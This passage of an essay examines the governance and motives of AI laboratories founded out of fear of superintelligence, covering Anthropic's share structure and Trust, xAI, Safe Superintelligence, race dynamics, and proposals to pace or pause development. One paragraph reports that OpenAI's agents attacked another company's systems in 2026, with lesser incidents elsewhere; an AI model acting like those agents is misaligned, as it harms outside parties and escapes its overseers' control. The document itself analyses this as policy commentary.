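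The founders hold 50.1% of the votes but own roughly 10% of the company. Together they have about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or 240 million each, which is twice the size of another block of 846.8 million shares that Lichtenberg reports is about 5% of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes.

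The seven founders must decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Four founders could therefore leave, and any two of the remaining three could then direct a majority of the general vote, including the Amodeis, who are brother and sister, if both stayed.

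In 2017, Musk asked OpenAI's other founders to let him appoint four of seven directors, and he was to own 51.20% of the shares. Anthropic gave those two powers to different groups. On a seven-member board, the founders would choose three directors and the Trust four, so the founders' directors could not outvote the Trust's if the Trust's four voted together. Outside investors lost the right to a board seat of their own.

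The power to overrule the Trust also seems to have passed from outside investors to people who work at the company. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, Fried's analysis from June, in which outside investors restrain the trustees, no longer describes the company.

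Employees may care more about safety than a pension fund does, and many joined Anthropic for that reason. But most of them probably own shares too. OpenAI's staff forced their board to take Altman back in 2023 by threatening to resign. Anthropic's staff could force trustees to reverse an unpopular decision by voting, which would be more orderly.

Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public shareholders cannot remove the board, so they influence the company mainly through the share price. When the price falls, employees become poorer and raising money becomes more expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when the company took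 in $16.8 billion. Anthropic must keep growing to pay these bills, however its shareholder votes are arranged.

Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. Before listing, Delaware law required plaintiffs to hold 2% of the shares, or roughly 340 million, which is more than any one founder's Class A holding. Now $2 million worth is enough. Few investors are likely to spend money on a case that would lower their own returns if they won, but a charity or a worried former employee might.

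Even then, a court would have to decide what benefits humanity. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said Anthropic has wide leeway to measure this for itself. According to the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis, Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's high offer even if they thought him unfit to own the site, whereas a benefit corporation's directors could have considered more than the price. Anthropic has this protection against a buyer as well as its founders' votes, while DeepMind had neither in 2014.

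### xAI

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. He presented the company as an answer to dangerous AI. In a television interview that April, he said he would build a system that tried to understand the universe, and that such a system would be unlikely to destroy humanity because people are an interesting part of it. This is a weak safeguard, because a system that found people interesting might still harm them, as biologists harm mice in experiments.

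xAI began as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up the status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. Nobody outside had the power to stop the change. Unlike OpenAI's charity, xAI had no attorney general to satisfy, and it had no equivalent of Anthropic's trustees.

In 2015 Musk wanted OpenAI to keep AI's power away from any one company or person, but his own laboratory, xAI, now belongs to SpaceX, which he controls. xAI merged with his social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public that June, and Musk controls most of its votes.

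### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting to dismiss Altman. The next month he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They founded it entirely out of concern about superintelligence, and the company called building superintelligence safely the most important technical problem of the time. It planned to sell nothing until it had succeeded, so that it would not have to rush out products for customers.

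This addressed commercial pressure but not concentrated power. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, gave outside overseers power over the companies they started. Sutskever had been such an overseer himself and had seen them fail. But without them, the people in charge can change the plan with no one else's agreement, except perhaps their investors'.

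A laboratory with no customers also depends more on investors, who can refuse to fund another year. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, from venture capital firms and later from Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic, which sells products, has raised $141 billion. Sutskever's plan therefore works only if the missing step toward superintelligence is a new idea that a small team can test cheaply. He has argued that it is, and that AI has returned to an age of research. If progress continues to depend mainly on compute, his company will have trouble keeping up.

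Sutskever had softened the plan by November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might release systems gradually. He thought people would prepare better for powerful AI if they could see it. Gross had left for Meta a few months earlier, after Meta tried to buy the company and Sutskever refused. The company's independence depended on whether the founder wanted to sell, as it had at DeepMind in 2013.

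### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop is the newest of these companies and fits the pattern least well. It is a public benefit corporation because Dean wanted room to consider things besides profit. The reported reasons for founding it did not include fear of superintelligence. Its legal form is not evidence of such fear either, since the eyewear company Warby Parker is also a public benefit corporation.

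Dean's group has a separate company, something DeepMind's founders never regained, but it still relies on Google for money and cloud computing. Shareholders normally elect the directors, so Google's control over the company depends largely on how large its stake becomes and whether its shares carry votes. Most of Google's shares in Anthropic are non-voting.

### The six laboratories compared

The table gives each laboratory's position in December 2026 unless it states another date.

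| Laboratory | Was fear of superintelligence a stated reason? | Legal form | Who appoints the board | Main funders | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Yes for Legg; less clear for Hassabis at the time | Ordinary company | Its shareholders; since 2014, Google | Thiel, then Google | Part of Google |
| OpenAI (2015) | Yes | Charity; since 2025 the charity controls a public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation | Donors, then Microsoft and other investors | Preparing to list |
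| Anthropic (2021) | Yes | Public benefit corporation | The Trust elects a majority, the founders' company the rest | Tallinn and others at first; later Amazon, Google and many more | Listed in November 2026 |
| xAI (2023) | Yes | Benefit corporation until 2024, then an ordinary company | SpaceX, where Musk has most of the votes | Musk and outside investors | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 |
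| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Yes | Ordinary company | Shareholders, with no outside guardians | Venture capital firms, Alphabet and Nvidia | Private company |
| Discovery Loop (2026) | None reported | Public benefit corporation | Normally shareholders | Google, a founding investor | Newly founded |

Google or its parent, Alphabet, has invested in at least four of the six laboratories. OpenAI's founders set out to create a counterweight to Google, but two of the people they recruited, Amodei and Sutskever, later started companies that Google helps fund.

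## Was building AI a sound response to fearing it?

The people who founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to build the technology they feared. Their emails, interviews and essays contain roughly the same argument, which has four premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI, whatever cautious people do.
2. The outcome depends on who builds it first.
3. A careful group can reach the front of the field.
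4. The group will stay careful once it is there.

When Sam Altman proposed an AI laboratory to Elon Musk in May 2015, he said he thought nobody could stop AI and wanted someone other than Google to develop it first. He also had to assume, without arguing for it, that his own group could catch up with Google and would behave well if it did.

The conclusion is less certain than any of its four premises. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴). A founder could still go ahead if every alternative looked worse, but would have reason to watch for signs that a premise was false.

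### Would somebody else have built it?

Google, Facebook and Baidu were hiring deep-learning researchers before OpenAI existed, and the field is now crowded. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). No single company could stop AI today by closing. But OpenAI and Anthropic are two of those American companies, so the decisions to found them helped create the competition that people now cite to justify those decisions.

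Even if AGI was bound to arrive, the date mattered. Suppose it would have come in 2050 without these laboratories and comes in 2030 with them. The founders would have been right that somebody would build it, but they would also have left safety researchers twenty fewer years to work.

Jaan Tallinn, who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, doubts that profitable technologies always get built. In an April 2026 interview with the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu, he pointed out that companies could probably have made money from cloning people, yet the world mostly left the technology alone. He also said that deliberate effort had limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

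Cloning is the easier case, because a country that bans it gives up little if its rivals carry on. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI, but the example is less encouraging. In 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and the plan failed within a year, as Yoshua Bengio recalled in an open letter in October 2026. Governments later limited how many countries had the bomb, but only after two of them had raced to build it.

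### Does it matter who builds it first?

Amodei (2026) gave the best defence of this premise in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the chance of disaster from building AI is not fixed, though people sometimes talk as if it were. Whether a company loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

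Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this response misses the main problem, which is that "nobody knows how to build the thing", by which he presumably meant a safe version. In the same remark, collected by the quotation site Quotewise, he said the problem was never that secret elites might get AI.

The two men disagree about how much care can reduce the risk. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 50% chance. If the careful laboratory wins the race, the risk falls by 45 percentage points, which would justify a good deal of racing. If the figures are instead 85% and 90%, winning reduces the risk by only 5 points, and humanity would gain much more from extra years to learn how to build AI safely.

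The evidence from 2026 does not settle which figures are closer. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems that July, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as OpenAI's (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). If he is right, the gap between a careful company and an average one is smaller than their safety records suggest.

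### Could a careful group reach the front and stay careful?

The founders were right that they could lead the field. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each started with a handful of people, and each has led it at some point.

Demis Hassabis's plan for DeepMind required a lead long enough to leave time for safety work. Tallinn told Hsu that the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, because people and ideas move between the companies and keep any one of them from getting far ahead. A laboratory that slows down alone now drops out of the race while the others continue.

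Tallinn said Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but waited because of safety concerns, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). OpenAI then set off the commercial race anyway by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic kept its promise to be careful but lost the chance to release first, and the public gained at most a few months before the race began.

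Tallinn was more hopeful in April 2026, after Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time. He called the delay the first serious counterexample to the rule that AI companies will not restrain themselves, and hoped it would ease some of the pressure on other companies. He was not directly involved in the decision.

Benton gives the usual explanation that such restraint is rare because competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Tallinn put the world's yearly spending on AI infrastructure and training at about $1 trillion and its spending on safety research at less than $1 billion. Comparing these totals exaggerates the neglect, since much of the trillion pays for data centres and electricity that also serve ordinary customers. But even if only a tenth of the trillion went on making AI more capable, that would still be more than 100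 times the spending on safety research.

### What Tallinn's money bought

Tallinn has put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, most of which do no basic AI research. He told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". He also wanted a say in labs he feared would take too many risks, according to *Pausing the AI Revolution?* on The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

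Tallinn's investment could displace money from careless investors only if the company would have raised the same amount without him. Suppose a laboratory wants $10 million and has offers of $15 million. If Tallinn puts in $1 million, someone else puts in $1 million less, and the research goes no faster. If the laboratory could otherwise raise only $9 million, his money pays for extra research. DeepMind had trouble raising money in its early years, so Tallinn's money probably displaced some from other investors and also paid for some extra research.

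He saw this problem when he led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He thought a laboratory focused on safety was great, but also thought, "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the rest. He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he expected it to conflict with his work for the Future of Life Institute, and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute.

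By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". The institute had organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign it. Anthropic said it never signed petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but he was no longer sure anyone should be doing this work.

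In 2026 Tallinn told Hsu that he could not make a company do anything it did not want to do, and that his influence at Anthropic had shrunk as the company grew. Hsu put his stake at around $10 billion, but got that figure from an AI system and warned that it might be completely wrong. Tallinn's plan to steer laboratories by investing in them seems to have failed, though if the estimate is even roughly right, the investment itself has done extremely well. He can now spend the proceeds on campaigning for regulation, which may turn out to be the best argument for having invested.

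### Yudkowsky's charge against OpenAI

Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought a spirit of cooperation had been growing among people who worked on AI and its dangers, and that Musk and his co-founders had destroyed it. He also objected to their early enthusiasm for openness, much as Scott Alexander had in 2015.

He has said that OpenAI came out of a conference on preventing an AI disaster, apparently the one in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended, but the connection is loose because it was Altman who proposed the laboratory, four months later. The founders also didn't ignore people who worried about safety. Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, who all became known for safety research, came to an early dinner about the project.

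Some readers of the forum LessWrong doubted that OpenAI had destroyed much cooperation between laboratories. In the discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one was sceptical that the laboratories would have cooperated between 2015 and 2021 without OpenAI. Google had already bought DeepMind, and Facebook had tried to, so companies were competing before OpenAI was founded.

In February 2023, Altman made the same charge against Yudkowsky, writing on Twitter that he had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky did help Hassabis reach Peter Thiel, though Altman was partly teasing a critic and benefits if the blame is shared. Warning about a technology can speed it up, because ambitious listeners may hear mainly that it is possible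 and will be very powerful.

### How could anyone tell?

Contributors to the same discussion listed ways OpenAI may have sped up the race. Coordination now had to involve two leading laboratories instead of one. OpenAI had encouraged the belief that researchers should share their work, which would make it harder for any laboratory to keep secrets when secrecy mattered. It had also published evidence that language models improve predictably as they get bigger, which drew in companies and investors who might otherwise have waited.

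Several kinds of evidence could support or weaken such claims:

- **A company changes its plans because of a rival.** OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT before Anthropic had a similar product, and Google's merger of its laboratories to catch up, are the strongest evidence of acceleration, because the people involved gave the rival as their reason.
- **Progress speeds up after a laboratory opens.** The rapid growth in the computing power behind landmark results began in 2012, so OpenAI cannot have started it.
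- **Other people were about to do the same thing.** Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Google had also built a capable chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but kept it from the public. OpenAI therefore probably advanced the public release of chatbots by more than it advanced the research.

The effect is harder to judge over longer periods. Without ChatGPT, Google would probably have released a chatbot later, perhaps by a year or more. But nobody can say confidently when AI would have reached its 2026 level if Musk had refused to fund OpenAI in 2015, because Sutskever, Altman and the money would all have gone somewhere else.

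Faster progress may also not always be worse. One participant in the discussion imagined that DeepMind had been first to discover what large language models could do. DeepMind had far more computing power than OpenAI, so it could have scaled the models up to AGI sooner after the discovery, leaving the world less time to prepare. On this view, an early warning from a poorer laboratory was useful. The argument has since weakened, because OpenAI used its discovery to raise the money it had lacked.

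Amodei now accepts part of the criticism of his own company. He wrote in November that leading the field helps Anthropic influence other companies but "also accelerates the field". He believes the influence is worth the acceleration, and calls the process a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

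Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pushes others both to improve their safety and to reach superintelligence sooner. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He adds that some recruits may praise Anthropic's safety practices mainly to show that they will fit in, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff.

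### Were the fears their real motives?

The founders said much the same things in private as in public, which is good evidence that they meant them. Musk sounded as alarmed in his private emails about DeepMind as he did in interviews, and Greg Brockman and Sutskever risked losing Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, when they sent him their 2017 letter about control of AGI. In the LessWrong discussion, someone who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years also described feeling "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times" about whether the company was increasing the danger.

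But talking about the danger also helped with recruiting. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Tallinn told Hsu that many leading researchers believe AI could get out of hand, so they respect a leader who admits this. He thinks Mark Zuckerberg had to spend billions of dollars on recruits partly because Zuckerberg had dismissed the risk. Tallinn still believes many of the leaders are sincere, but an executive's warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity when they also help with hiring.

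Brockman's private journal shows how mixed his motives were in 2017, when the founders were arguing about turning OpenAI into a business. Musk's lawyers showed parts of it to the jury in 2026. In one entry he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another he wrote that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. He also worried that if the founders promised to remain a nonprofit and changed course three months later, the promise would have been a lie. OpenAI said Musk's side had taken the entries out of context.

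Brockman did not write the journal for an audience, so it is strong evidence both that he wanted to be rich and that he recognised the ethical problem. It is much weaker evidence of why he helped to found OpenAI two years earlier, when he joined a charity that could not give him shares.

A better test is how the founders acted when fear and ambition conflicted. Someone moved only by fear should have been willing to let a trustworthy rival lead. Musk tried to buy DeepMind, helped start OpenAI as a competitor, and then asked for a majority stake in it. Hassabis wanted there to be only one project, his own. Amodei left OpenAI to start a third laboratory. Each had reasons to distrust the others, but it is suspicious that each concluded he should build AI himself.

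The founders need not have been lying. Bengio says in his October letter that for years he minimised his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, meaning he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. The founders acknowledged the danger that Bengio had avoided, but they may have reasoned in a similar way when they decided to respond by building AI.

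### How the histories judge them

Four books cover much of this story and judge the founders differently. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* is the most sympathetic, at least toward Hassabis, but it is harsh on Musk.

Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a gifted dealmaker who loves speed and risk, believes in technological progress almost religiously, and avoids confrontation so much that people come away with different ideas of what he has promised. Hagey attributes much of OpenAI's trouble to his character.

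Parmy Olson puts more weight on money. Her *Supremacy* (2024) describes Altman and Hassabis as idealists who wanted to build AGI for everyone's benefit and tried to protect it from corporate control. Both needed enormous amounts of computing power, and Altman ended up strengthening Microsoft while Hassabis strengthened Google. Olson also argues that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions.

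Karen Hao is the harshest critic. In *Empire of AI* (2025), she compares OpenAI to a colonial empire that takes other people's data, labour and natural resources and justifies this with a civilising mission. She thinks this mission helped OpenAI attract talented staff and money, and was vague enough for its leaders to reinterpret as needed. She also suggests that Altman echoed Musk's language about AI to win him over. In her view, people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it share a belief that lets a few companies take control of the technology.

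Differences in access explain some of the disagreement. Mallaby had long interviews with Hassabis, and Hagey interviewed Altman, while OpenAI refused to cooperate with Hao, who relied heavily on current and former employees and on people affected by the industry. Olson's explanation best fits the history of the two laboratories' governance, because very different people ran short of money and made similar concessions. Hao's explanation, that belief in the mission can excuse almost any compromise, better accounts for why they kept going once they knew what they would have to give up for the money, and it does not require the founders to have been insincere.

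### Slowing down or leaving

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Tallinn, whose institute organised the 2023 letter proposing the pause, had instead wanted to give society time to react to the new technology.

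Two months later Amodei took first steps. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by at least six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much difference such measures would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave these medians, which have wide uncertainty around them:

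| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait after each new model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay achieves so little in this model because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can improve their methods while they wait and train a better model in January than they would have trained in November. Lifland suspects the estimate is slightly too low, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the delay to gain even a month.

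Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race. But if Lifland is right, the delay may also do little to weaken Anthropic's technical position, which makes it weaker evidence that a leading company can hold back when doing so would put it at a disadvantage. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

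Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but the people who would have to make that judgment have spent years and enormous sums acting on that belief.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down only in the United States cannot be enough. His plan depends on governments, and so does Amodei's, except for Anthropic's own first steps.

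Bengio doubts that enough regulation will come in time. In his letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff to leave. He accepted that they had real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes mainly made the next model easier to release. He also rejected the claim that an American company, or one company in particular, must be first, because he thought none of them was ready to build AI safely.

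The strongest reason to stay is that the staff who worry most are the most likely to report a danger or refuse to ignore it. If they all leave, their colleagues will make the same decisions with less argument. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they could overturn a board's decision, though they used that power to restore a chief executive. But a safety researcher who stays lends the company some of their credibility, and may slowly absorb the atmosphere "of almost resignation" about the race that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described.

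Employees who leave do not always lose access. Benton went to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' systems, and Amodei named METR as an example of the outside evaluators he wants inside every leading laboratory. If companies give these evaluators the access he has promised, some critics could see nearly as much as employees do without being paid by the company.

Bengio also needs to staff his own laboratory, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He says it answers to no shareholders and that he has a plan to raise billions more. He is asking people to trust a version of the argument that OpenAI's founders made in 2015. OpenAI also began without shareholders, but it changed its structure when donors could not supply billions. LawZero may avoid this if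 governments keep paying and its approach needs less computing than its rivals'.
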